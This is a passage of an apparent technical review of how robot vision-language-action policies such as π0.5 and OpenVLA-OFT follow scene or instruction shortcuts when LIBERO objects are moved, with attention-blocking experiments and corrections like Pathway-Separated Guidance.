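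Giving a policy a blank instruction shows whether it can act on the scene alone, but not whether it would ignore a real instruction. Naming a different target is a better test, but success rates alone can't show what the policy followed, because a policy that repeats the original task and one that goes to the new target's training location both score zero.

### Keeping the scene and changing the request

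In their Task-paired test, Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded where the gripper first closed. They kept the original arrangement in five Object scenes but gave the policy the instruction for another object on the table. They took the instruction word for word from training, so unfamiliar phrasing can't explain a failure. They chose scenes in which the requested object stood away from its training location, and that location differed from the original task's. Following the scene, the instruction or the object would therefore each take the arm to a different place.

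| Policy | Episodes | Original task's location | Requested object's training location | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA behaved as though the instruction hadn't changed, and SmolVLA mostly did the same. The three π policies responded to the new instruction but went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. Only two of the 1,000 first gripper closes landed on the requested object, both by π0.5.

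π0.5 did much better under the Position perturbation. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but its results there depended heavily on which object had moved, so the Task-paired scenes may simply have requested harder ones.

The scene shortcut could be an artefact of the instruction fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code, which would make every policy appear to follow the scene. The π policies clearly received the new instructions, or they would also have gone to the original task's location. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA probably received them too, based on Zhang and colleagues' test of LIBERO-PRO's Task perturbation on the Goal suite. When they asked for the wine bottle in the scene where the original task was to put the cream cheese in the bowl, OpenVLA-OFT's gripper first closed on the bottle in 70% of episodes. When asked to put the bottle, instead of the bowl, on the plate, TurboVLA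 closed on the bottle every time.

These Goal results also show that those two policies don't always take the scene shortcut. When the scene isn't enough to identify the task, they use the instruction. Training data may therefore explain some of the contrast between the two groups in the Task-paired comparison. Its OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA networks were fine-tuned only on the Object suite, where the scene is always enough, whereas the official π0.5 had also trained on the Goal suite, where it isn't.

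The instruction shortcut probably doesn't explain all of this behavior. For the full Task perturbation, Zhang and colleagues used an OpenVLA-OFT network fine-tuned on all four suites. One task asked for the alphabet soup in the cream cheese scene. Under the rules for choosing scenes, the soup was probably already at its training location, so a policy that went to the location it had learned for that instruction would have reached it. SmolVLA and the three π policies reached the soup in every episode, but OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA never did.

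The table gives Reach on the Task perturbation, with 500 episodes per cell.

| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 45.2% | 20.4% |
| SmolVLA | 10.0% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| TurboVLA | 0.0% | 31.4% | 20.6% |
| π0-FAST | 10.0% | 54.2% | 63.6% |
| π0 | 10.0% | 33.2% | 55.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 65.4% | 55.4% |

The soup task accounts for the entire 10% that SmolVLA, π0-FAST and π0 scored on Object. The higher scores on the other suites aren't clear evidence of visual grounding. On Goal, the requested objects are where they were in training, so a policy can reach them from memory. On Spatial, the instruction often names a bowl at a location that another training task uses, such as the stove, so a policy using the instruction shortcut would find a bowl there too. This could explain why the π policies did so much better on Spatial than the policies that follow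 the scene.

### What happens when the instruction is new

The Task-paired instructions were all familiar from training. Chen and colleagues altered instructions as well as scenes, and their annotator labelled what π0.5 did in 381 episodes. The policy stayed with the original task's behaviour in 200, did what was asked or nearly so in 101, performed a different task from training in 59, and combined pieces of familiar tasks in 5. The other 16 ended without a coherent movement.

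When the researchers changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, π0.5 performed some other training task in 21 of 30 episodes. When they changed the destination on Spatial, the arm still followed the original path to the plate in all 30 episodes. The scene shortcut could explain this, but so could an instruction shortcut, if the edited instruction is still closest to the original one. Chen and colleagues' model allows for the second explanation because k(ℓ) can stay the same when a few words change.

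To test whether the network's internal state already reflected the wrong choice, researchers examined 45 Goal episodes in which π0.5 had performed the wrong training task. For each episode, they recorded the internal state that the action tokens read, then computed the same state for each of the suite's ten training instructions in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 cases, the closest match was the task the arm had performed, and in 43 that task was among the three closest. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified the performed task in 22 cases. The network's state therefore contains information about its choice that the words alone don't supply.

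That is only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also replaced the state while the robot was running. At every replanning step in an Object scene, π0.5's action tokens read a stored state from a different task instead of the live one. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 controls. The same kind of replacement in GR00T-N1.7 worked in 121 of 200 episodes.

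Neither policy completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the stored state included a frozen image of another scene. That image also makes it unclear whether the words or the picture redirected the arm. In a separate test on recorded frames from the UR5e robot, replacing only the instruction part of the state shifted the predicted movement to another target in about three-quarters of 48 pairs, and replacing only the vision part did so in about one-fifth. No robot moved in that test, but it agrees with the simulated result that instructions largely determine π0.5's choice of target.

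### Does the policy still locate the moved object?

A policy that returns to the old location may have lost the ability to find objects by name, or it may still have that ability but not use it. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the words that name the object to the image patches that show it, which they call name attention. A value of 1 is the average for the camera's image, as in their measurements at different distances.

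Researchers moved each of nine objects to six new places and measured the attention from the first image, with the wrist camera blank. As a control, they changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene and measured the same patches again.

| Policy | Attention to the object when the instruction names it | Attention to the same patches when it names another object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
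| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Only π0.5's name attention clearly follows the moved object. When the wine bottle moved, the share of the name's attention on its new location rose from 0% to 30%. For the other eight objects, at most 2% stayed at the training location. In OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, attention to an object is almost the same whether or not the instruction names it. π0-FAST's attention roughly doubles when the instruction names the object, so it may still be somewhat sensitive to names, but the level remains close to the image average. The π policies already differed in this way before they were fine-tuned on LIBERO. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure TurboVLA.

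π0.5 doesn't do this equally well for every object. In a separate measurement, the words "BBQ sauce" drew less attention to the sauce than another object's name did in all ten test images. For the alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the object's own name always drew the most. π0.5 still never reached the moved pudding, so high name attention doesn't guarantee a reach.

A policy with low name attention may still be able to locate objects. The values are averages over all of a network's layers and attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, so they could hide a few heads that find objects well. SmolVLA also divides the image into 64 patches instead of 256, so each patch mixes more of the object with its surroundings.

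The main difficulty is that attention from the words to the image doesn't show what controls the arm. The action tokens can draw on the image tokens, and the image tokens can draw on the words, which is the opposite direction from name attention. Zhang and colleagues checked the image tokens by replacing only the object's name in the instruction and measuring how much each token's contents changed. In π0.5, the tokens showing the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the picture. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the rest. The name evidently reaches the right image tokens in π0.5, but this doesn't show that the arm uses it.

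### Blocking the instruction's two routes to the arm

To test that, Zhang and colleagues intervened on the network. π0.5's action tokens can receive the instruction by two routes:

- Image tokens attend to the words, and action tokens then attend to those image tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this the grounding pathway.
- Action tokens attend to the words themselves. This is the direct pathway.

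Tokens exchange information only through attention, so setting certain attention weights to zero blocks information from passing along a given route. The researchers did this in every layer, in every head and at every step from noise to movement, leaving the images and the instruction unaltered. They also checked that the blocking worked. When the image tokens were blocked from the words, scrambling the word order did not change the image tokens. When the action tokens were blocked from the instruction tokens, altering the contents of the instruction tokens did not change the predicted movement.

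They ran the cuts under the Position perturbation on the five Object tasks from their first-close test. The table gives π0.5's first closes over 200 episodes per row. For the two ambiguous tasks, it lists closes on the target under the suite's other target location, with their number in brackets.

| What the researchers blocked | On the target | At its training location | At the other target location | Elsewhere | Successes |
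|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 119 | 14 (14) | 38 | 15 |
| Image tokens reading the instruction | 0 | 112 | 33 (6) | 55 | 5 |
| Action tokens reading the instruction | 64 | 61 | 41 (40) | 34 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 (7) | 36 | 8 |

Blocking the image tokens removed all 29 reaches, which suggests that π0.5 had been using its ability to locate objects. Returns to the training location also fell slightly, from 119 to 112, while the gripper more often closed at the other target location or somewhere else.

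Blocking the action tokens instead raised reaches from 29 to 64, or from about 24% to 53% of the 120 episodes where a reach could count. Closes at the training location fell by almost half. Task success rose from 15 to 81 episodes, although that count includes the ambiguous tasks. With both routes blocked, reaches fell to 4, so the extra reaches must have depended on the image route.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that π0.5 uses what it finds in the image, but that the instruction, acting through the direct pathway, usually overrides it and sends the arm to the old location. This would also explain why standard tests don't reveal the conflict, since both routes lead to the same object when it hasn't moved. With everything in its original place, the arm still reached in 199 of 200 episodes when the action tokens were blocked from the instruction, and the policy succeeded in 196 episodes with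 or without the block.

The researchers repeated each cut for 250 episodes from 50 start states. Blocking the image tokens lowered reaches from 35 to 0, and blocking the action tokens raised them to 71. This is reassuring but not an independent replication, because 100 of the 250 starting conditions also appeared in the first run.

The repeat also tested the image cut on the original scenes, where the gripper still reached the target in 213 of 250 episodes. Most of the misses came from one of the five tasks, and the other four were nearly unaffected. The cut therefore doesn't cripple the policy in general, and damage to the network alone doesn't explain why the gripper stopped reaching moved objects entirely.

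### What the direct route carries

Blocking only the words that name the target removed all the reaches on the image route, just as blocking the whole instruction did. On the direct route, it left 30 reaches, compared with 29 when nothing was blocked. The other words of an Object instruction are nearly the same for every task, but they may still point to a location, because each word's token already contains information from the others by the time the action tokens attend to it. For example, the token for "basket" may carry information about the soup.

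The clearest evidence that the direct route carries a location comes from giving the two routes different instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the alphabet soup and the orange juice, running 50 episodes per combination. In the first comparison for the soup task, the image tokens always read the soup instruction. When the action tokens also read that instruction, the gripper closed at the soup's training location in 29 episodes and reached for the moved soup in 21. When they read another object's instruction or nothing, the counts were 9 and 41.

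In the orange juice task, the researchers gave the image tokens the juice instruction and the action tokens the instruction for an object trained at the suite's other target location. The gripper closed at that other object's training location in 16 episodes. It never closed there when the action tokens had the juice instruction or none. When the image tokens had no instruction and the action tokens had the other object's, the gripper went to that object's training location in all 50 episodes, up from 30 when neither group of tokens had an instruction.

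So an instruction readable only by the action tokens can send the arm to where its object stood in training. But this worked for only one of the two instructions in each task, and Zhang and colleagues tested only two tasks. The 30 closes with no instruction also show that the arm tends to go to one place in that scene by default.

Across the five tasks, π0.5 with both routes blocked also still closed its gripper at the target's training location in 86 of 200 episodes and at the suite's other target location in 74. Much of its tendency to reach for familiar places therefore doesn't depend on the instruction. It could come from the scene, or from a general tendency to reach for the only two places where Object targets stood. The direct pathway adds to this but is only part of the cause of π0.5's failure.

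### The same cuts in π0

Neither cut made π0 reach for the moved object. With the action tokens blocked from the instruction, it still closed its gripper at the training location in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 with no cut.

Blocking the image tokens did change where the gripper closed. It closed only 126 times at the training location and 72 times at the suite's other target location, 31 of them on the target in the two ambiguous tasks. The 22 added successes can be misleading, because π0 may have gone to a familiar spot that happened to hold the right object. No reaches count under the conservative criterion. Blocking both routes gave a similar split of 128 and 69.

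Judging by those counts, π0's instruction shortcut seems to run through the image tokens. The arm returned to the training location almost every time when only the image route was open, and behaved about as it did with no instruction when only the direct route was open. Zhang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but they report that the name changes the wrong parts of the image in π0. If the inference is right, "grounding pathway" is a misleading term for this route in π0, because the route carries the instruction to the arm without locating the object.

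A correction built on π0.5's cuts shouldn't be expected to work on π0. Both policies make the same mistake under the Position perturbation, but only π0.5 has a usable signal for the moved object.

### Is it only replay?

Li concluded that these policies rely on memorised trajectories instead of an understanding of objects, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that they do no localisation during an episode. Earlier tests had already made it unlikely that π0.5 literally replays trajectories. The cuts add evidence against the stronger claim that it never uses the location of the named object. Preventing the image tokens from reading the object's name reduced reaches from 29 to zero, which couldn't have happened if π0.5 never used that location.

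For the other policies, the evidence fits a narrower version of the claim well, which is that they choose a destination from memory and visual feedback may then help them grasp whatever is there. In π0 and π0-FAST the instruction selects the destination, while in OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA the scene does whenever the scenes differ. In SmolVLA both play a part, but the scene usually dominates. The researchers didn't apply the cuts to π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA or TurboVLA, so the evidence for those four shows only where the gripper went and, except in TurboVLA, where the attention fell. A weak average in the attention measurements can't rule out a location signal that the arm doesn't use.

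The most detailed account of π0.5 comes from one preprint, whose cuts cover one fine-tuned network on five tasks from one suite. Other work supports parts of it. Zhang and colleagues report that *VLA-Trace* (2026) also found that blocking the action tokens' direct access to the instruction barely affects success on the original LIBERO tasks. They also cite *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), in which image tokens taken from a run with a different instruction could redirect π0.5 to that instruction's target. That study also found location information in later text tokens, so π0.5 may not hold it only in the image tokens.

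None of these results from other groups tests the central claim, that the direct pathway pulls the arm away from a moved object. Masking attention also produces a network that was never trained in that form, and after a relocation it could behave differently from the intact policy in ways that tests on the original scenes don't show. Even on the most favourable reading, 61 of 200 first gripper closes were still at the old location after the direct pathway was removed.

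## Why does training on demonstrations produce this, and does broader pretraining prevent it?

In LIBERO's demonstrations, the arm always goes to the named object, which is always in nearly the same spot. A network that copies those movements can learn to go to the object or to the spot, and it will match the demonstrations about equally well either way.

### Two rules with nearly the same loss

Suppose that in every demonstration for a given instruction, the requested object is within a short distance of the same place. A network trained on these demonstrations could learn to find the object in the image and aim for it, or it could learn to aim for that place whenever it receives the instruction.

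These two aims never differ by more than r. Suppose that shifting the aim by a distance d changes the predicted action by at most Kd, where K is a constant. With the absolute-difference loss that OpenVLA-OFT uses, it follows that

L(aim at p) − L(aim at x) ≤ Kr.

If LIBERO's scene files use metres, the bowl in the drawer task starts somewhere in a square 5 cm wide, so r is about 3.5 cm, the distance from the centre of the square to a corner. When a test moves the object by a distance D, the network that aims at p misses by about D. In LIBERO-PRO's Object swaps, D was between 17.9 and 38.2 cm. Because the training loss depends on r and not on D, a network can have an almost perfect loss and still miss by a wide margin.

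The gap in loss is small but not zero, because a gripper that closes 3.5 cm off target may miss a small object. Training therefore gives the network some incentive to use the image. But the network can close the gap entirely by aiming at whatever object is nearest to p. In the demonstrations that object is the right one, so this rule has exactly the same loss as finding the named object, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. Chen and colleagues' tests with shifted and swapped groceries suggest that π0.5 often follows the nearest-object rule.

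### Ten groceries and two places

The Object suite has two target locations, each used in five tasks, and all 50 demonstrations for an instruction go to the same location. A network can therefore learn which location goes with each instruction without learning what the object, such as a can of alphabet soup, looks like.

The training images do show groceries in other places, as in the five original scenes that Zhang and colleagues used for their Task-paired test, but no demonstration includes an instruction to pick them up there. A network can therefore be trained on images of the soup in several spots without any example showing that "alphabet soup" refers to the can rather than a location.

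When different rules give equal losses, which one a network learns depends on what it can already do and what it learns most easily. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that neural networks learn simple patterns first. Matching ten instructions to two places is presumably simpler than searching an image, unless the network can already search, which is one reason to expect pretraining to matter.

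### Experiments that vary the demonstrations

Xing and colleagues studied a related shortcut, in which a policy uses the camera's viewpoint to decide what to do. They divide the things that vary in a dataset into task-relevant factors u, such as the object's position and the instruction, and irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint. If u and v are correlated in the training data, a network can use v as a shortcut. They measure the correlation with normalised mutual information,

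Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where H is entropy, which measures how varied a factor is, and I is how much knowing one factor reveals about the other. Ī is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

For a dataset made of two equal parts that have no values of u or v in common, they prove that

Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each part, in bits. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away. With five equally common tasks and five equally common viewpoints in each part, C is about 9.3 and Ī falls to 0.30. If the parts share some tasks or viewpoints, the upper limit on Ī falls further.

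The formula also works for LIBERO-Object if u is the target's name and v is its location, though Xing and colleagues don't apply it this way. Each half of the suite has five names and one location, so C is 4.6 and Ī is 0.46. This moderate value understates the problem because it averages how well the name predicts the location with how well the location predicts the name. The location only narrows the ten names to five, but the name fully determines the location, and a network needs only the name to take the shortcut.

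To test the theory, the researchers trained policies on two groups of LIBERO-Spatial scenes, each with its own range of camera viewpoints and its own set of object positions. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped, so a policy that relied on the viewpoint would perform the wrong task. They used three policies: Diffusion Policy, which takes no instruction; MiniVLA, a model with fewer than a billion parameters that they trained from scratch; and π0, which they fine-tuned from its pretrained weights.

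All three policies failed completely with some versions of the training data and had some success with others. They did better when each of the data's two parts covered a wider range of viewpoints and when the two ranges were closer together. Using more object positions in each part helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy, which the paper attributes to its lack of language input. So π0's robot pretraining didn't prevent it from learning a shortcut from the fine-tuning data.

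More variety in training can also reduce a policy's success. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success with the exchanged pairings fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task. LIBERO-Object has a similar weakness, since it varies the objects but keeps each target in its own fixed location.

Xing and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm. In the fine-tuning data, each of two camera viewpoints was paired with one object and its instruction. They then tried adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, and separately tried using an image-generation model to produce the missing views of the original demonstrations. The table gives the results for new combinations of viewpoint and instruction. The shortcut score is a human rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the policy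 performed the task associated with the viewpoint.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original two objects | 0.6 | 20% |
| Third object added, seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Missing viewpoints generated | 0.15 | 55% |

The scores are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 trials per row. If so, the two improvements over the original data are probably real, but the difference between 75% and 55% could be due to chance.

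The policy stopped following the viewpoint for the original two objects after it was trained on a third object seen from both sides, even though the demonstrations of the original two didn't change. If location works the same way, moving some objects in the demonstrations might teach a policy to find others that never moved. The experiment doesn't test this, and its shortcut is closer to the scene shortcut of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA than to the instruction shortcut of the π policies.

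### Retraining on altered scenes

Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 new trajectories covering six kinds of altered LIBERO scene. The table shows its success rates on LIBERO-Plus. The "before" column gives results for the version trained on all four suites.

| Change in the test | In the new training data? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | yes | 55.6% | 92.8% |
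| Image noise | yes | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Instruction wording | yes | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | yes | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | yes | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Layout | added objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Arm's starting pose | no | 21.7% | 30.3% |

The training set contained no moved targets because Fei and colleagues made it by replaying the actions from the original demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. This works if only the lighting or the camera has changed, but a replayed movement misses an object that has moved far. They left out changes to the target's pose because they couldn't generate such trajectories reliably.

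Every new trajectory sends the arm to the same place as before. The scenes look more varied, but the arm could still be reaching for either the object or its usual place. The Layout score rose by 8.9 points, about as much as the score for a new starting pose, which the training data didn't vary. The Layout gain may therefore reflect a general improvement rather than a better ability to find moved targets.

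Demonstrations that do move the target seem to work much better, as Chen and colleagues found when they trained π0.5 on rearranged scenes. On their real arm, adding demonstrations of a single arrangement made almost no difference. The loss argument predicts both results, since only varied arrangements make the place rule a worse fit.

CALVIN offers a rougher check, because its blocks start at varied positions in the training data. The standard test puts them in fixed positions, so Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and kept everything else the same. The average number of tasks completed out of five fell from 4.17 to 3.14 for X-VLA. For two older policies, it fell from 3.24 to 2.50 (GR-1) and from 2.37 to 1.87 (RoboFlamingo).

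They conclude that the policies had overfit to the fixed test positions. Those positions may instead be easier, since all three policies lost a similar share of their score, between 21% and 25%. These policies still lost far less than most do after LIBERO-PRO's swaps, which would make sense if varied demonstrations had kept them from relying on a fixed place to reach. But the benchmarks and policies differ in too many ways to be sure.

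### What a LIBERO score can measure

A policy that can match the demonstrations without finding the named object can also do well on a test that resembles them. Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately weak policy for LIBERO that did well without any robot pretraining. It also had no information about what any word means, because it replaced the instruction with learned values that start out random.

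Its best saved versions averaged 97.6% across the four suites. The final versions averaged 95.1%, with 98.2% on Spatial, 99.4% on Object, 94.8% on Goal and 88.0% on Long. Choosing the best version adds 2.5 points on average but doesn't change the conclusion that a policy can score well on LIBERO without reading.

Some full-sized policies can also succeed without the instruction. When Fei and colleagues blanked it, OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object barely changed. They report a significant drop only on Long. The lack of one on Goal is puzzling because all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy shouldn't be able to pick the right task without the instruction. In Li's version of this test, π0 usually failed on Goal.

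There is much weaker evidence that a policy can score well without looking at the object. Jiang and colleagues' policy still receives camera images, and Fei and colleagues' black-image test suggests that other policies need them too, if only to correct their aim. Hiding only the target object would be a better test, but neither group did this.

High scores are harder to get this way on other benchmarks. Policies of the same basic design scored 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 18.8% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with best published scores of 95.8% and 79.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of objects and scenes in RoboTwin 2.0 leaves fewer shortcuts.

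LIBERO scores are also a poor guide to small improvements. Papers usually publish only an average, which often isn't enough to tell whether one policy beat another by more than chance. Jiang and colleagues could confirm a statistically significant gain for only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO. Some of the others may be real, but a developer who picks the policy with the highest LIBERO score can't expect to get the one best at finding objects. π0 and π0.5 are only 2.5 points apart on the original tasks, although π0.5's name attention is about eight times as high.

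### What happens to name attention during robot training

π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Developers trained each on a large pool of robot data to produce a base model and then fine-tuned it on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues measured name attention at all three stages, using nine objects that they had moved to new places.

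In PaliGemma, the words that name an object attend to its new location well above the image average. For example, when a wine bottle was moved, the attention moved with it. The π0.5 base model attends to moved objects at a similar level, but in the π0 and π0-FAST base models, this attention drops below the image average. Of these three base models, π0.5 attended most to the moved object for all nine objects.

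Fine-tuning on LIBERO didn't close the gap between π0.5 and the other two, so π0 must have lost its name attention during the earlier robot training. LIBERO's two target locations can't be the cause. The earlier data may have had a similar fault, because robot datasets often tie an instruction to one laboratory and one kind of scene.

Xing and colleagues found this pattern in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Of its 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appear in more than one of its component datasets. They list π0 and π0-FAST among the models trained on a selection from it. They also show three policies trained on the collection that went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different component dataset, when asked to put a spoon on a towel. More data doesn't necessarily help if each part has its own scenes and tasks.

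π0.5 shows that ambiguous demonstrations don't have to erase a network's ability to locate objects. It kept its name attention through fine-tuning on LIBERO, but its arm still usually went to the old location on the Object suite. Its broader pretraining may explain why it does better than π0, but it clearly doesn't prevent the failure. Zhang and colleagues measured attention in the base models, not where their arms went, so it isn't clear whether π0.5's tendency to return to a familiar place began with LIBERO or earlier.

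### Broader data or a protected backbone?

There are at least two plausible reasons why π0.5 kept its name attention and the other two didn't.

π0.5 may generalise better because it learned from broader data, as Zhou and colleagues suggested. If its training mixture included ordinary image-and-text tasks, it would have kept learning to connect words with things in pictures. Robot data with more varied scenes could also have helped by making location a less reliable cue. Xing and colleagues favour this second kind of explanation. They describe π0.5's data as carefully controlled, with some factors fixed and others varied systematically, but they didn't test whether that is why it generalises better.

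The training method may also have protected the vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which training a model to produce actions weakened its original visual and language abilities. One of the works they cite, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), proposes a way to limit this damage. It stops the action expert's training signal from changing the vision-language model's weights, and trains the vision-language model on other objectives instead. If Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 this way, that could explain why its name attention survived.

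π0-FAST is a small piece of evidence against protection as the whole explanation. It predicts actions as tokens and has no separate action expert, so it never received the signal that this method blocks, yet it lost its name attention as well. Predicting action tokens might do its own damage, however, and π0-FAST could have lost the ability for a different reason from π0.

Comparing the three models can't settle the question. The data, the training method, and other details such as the length of training may all have changed between π0 and π0.5, and there is only one model of each kind. High name attention is only one sign of visual grounding. The evidence linking it to better reaching comes from a handful of policies, and π0.5 never reached some of the objects that its name attention followed.

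### Does model size matter?

None of these experiments is a controlled test of model size. Xing and colleagues deliberately used different settings for Diffusion Policy, MiniVLA and π0, and they warn that the scores aren't comparable across models. The six policies that Zhang and colleagues compared differ in architecture and training data. A controlled test would require training the same architecture at several sizes on the same data and then moving the objects.

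The available comparisons don't suggest that model size alone solves the problem. OpenVLA-OFT, which has about 7 billion parameters, and the compact SmolVLA both had a Reach of almost zero on LIBERO-PRO's Object swaps. π0 and π0.5 started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, and only π0.5 reached any of the moved objects.

Jiang and colleagues found that a much smaller policy can nearly match a large one when its training demonstrations start close to the test positions. On SimplerEnv, a simulated version of real robot setups, X-VLA reported 92 successes in 96 episodes with a 900-million-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each of the four tasks, using 120 scripted demonstrations per task that started within a few millimetres of the test positions. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of the 96 episodes. The researchers tuned the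 demonstrations to score well on this fixed test, so the result doesn't show how the policies would do if the objects moved further away.

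## Which corrections send the arm to the moved object, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried changing how a trained policy computes its movements, retraining it, and using a separate model to locate the object. Each approach has raised success rates under LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation, but none has restored them to their level on the original tasks.

### Pathway-Separated Guidance

When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0.5's action tokens from reading the instruction, the arm reached moved objects more often, but in only 64 of 200 episodes. They then developed Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which also strengthens the policy's own signal for where the object is. PSG requires no retraining, and the policy is not given the object's location.

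At each of the ten steps in which π0.5 turns noise into actions, it predicts a velocity v. PSG makes the network predict twice more from the same images, instruction and partly formed chunk, with some of the attention blocked each time:

- In one prediction, the overview camera's image tokens can't read the noun phrases in the instruction, such as "the alphabet soup" and "the basket". Subtracting this prediction from v gives v_g, the grounding effect.
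- In the other, the action tokens can't read the instruction at all. Subtracting this prediction from v gives v_d, the direct effect.

The grounding effect is the part of the movement that depends on the names reaching the image tokens, so it should point towards the named object. The direct effect tends to pull the arm to the object's training location. PSG replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d, where a = 5 and b = 1.

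In an invented example, negative velocities move the arm toward the soup's old location and positive ones toward its new location. The unmodified policy predicts −2. Without the names in the image tokens it predicts −3, so v_g is +1. Without the direct route it predicts 0, so v_d is −2. PSG then gives −2 + 5 + 2 = +5, and the arm moves toward the soup's new location.

PSG applies the formula to the six numbers that move and turn the hand, but leaves the gripper command unchanged. Each time the policy replans, the network processes the images and instruction twice instead of once, and its action expert runs 30 times instead of 10. On one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, each replan took about 0.25 seconds, compared with about 0.16 for the unmodified policy.

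### Which objects PSG helps with

On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite under the Position perturbation, PSG raised Reach from 22.0% to 52.6% and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same result. Across the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, average Reach rose from 62.6% to 76.5% and average success from 31.7% to 44.7%.

The table lists Reach, then success, for each Object task, with 50 episodes per cell. It also includes CAG and RSS, two other corrections discussed below.

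| Object | π0.5 | π0.5 with PSG | π0.5 with CAG | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet soup | 42% / 38% | 84% / 72% | 10% / 10% | 98% / 26% |
| Cream cheese | 100% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Salad dressing | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 50% |
| BBQ sauce | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 86% |
| Ketchup | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Tomato sauce | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 92% |
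| Butter | 50% / 28% | 100% / 100% | 62% / 36% | 100% / 100% |
| Milk | 0% / 0% | 92% / 82% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 92% |
| Chocolate pudding | 0% / 0% | 48% / 40% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Orange juice | 28% / 6% | 100% / 14% | 94% / 20% | 94% / 2% |

PSG's gains come almost entirely from five objects, and it does practically nothing for the salad dressing, BBQ sauce, ketchup and tomato sauce. The attention measurements help explain this, because amplifying a location signal is useless if the signal doesn't point to the object. PSG added 21 to 36 reaches in 50 episodes for each of the soup, butter, pudding and juice, whose names reliably draw π0.5's attention to the objects, but none for the BBQ sauce, whose name doesn't.

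The same limit applies across policies. Zhang and colleagues ran PSG on π0, in which the attention tied to an object's name doesn't follow the object when it is moved. With PSG, π0 reached the target in 6 of 500 Object episodes, up from none without it, but completed no tasks.

### Was PSG tuned to the test?

Zhang and colleagues chose a and b on 11 tasks, using ten start states that are also among the 50 in the final evaluation. Three of those tasks (the soup, the butter and the pudding) are in the Object suite and account for about 60% of PSG's gain in Object success.

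In the 280 Object episodes that share neither a task nor a start state with the tuning runs, Reach rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%. Success rose by 14 points in these episodes, compared with 24 on the full suite.

The smaller gain probably comes more from which objects are in the held-out set than from overfitting the two numbers. In 200 episodes from start states outside the tuning set, PSG reached the target 98 to 107 times at every value of a that the researchers tried between 1 and 8, compared with 42 times for the unmodified policy. The milk is the clearest sign that PSG works beyond the tasks used to develop it. Its Reach went from zero to 92%, although it was in neither the tuning runs nor the attention-blocking experiments that led to the method.

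Both halves of the correction contribute. In the same 200 episodes, removing only the direct effect gave 75 reaches and 58 successes, and amplifying only the grounding effect gave 89 reaches and 52 successes. Doing both gave 105 reaches and 84 successes.

### Results by distance

PSG also extended π0.5's range when the object's old location was empty. In the Goal test, it raised Reach from 55% to 100% at 20 to 30 cm and from 24% to 50% beyond 30 cm.

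Success rose from 47.5% to 85.0% when the object had moved less than 20 cm and from 57.5% to 75.0% at 20 to 30 cm, but only from 6% to 13% beyond 30 cm. But when the bowl had moved 23.7 cm, success fell from nine of ten episodes to five, although the gripper closed on the bowl first in every episode with both policies.

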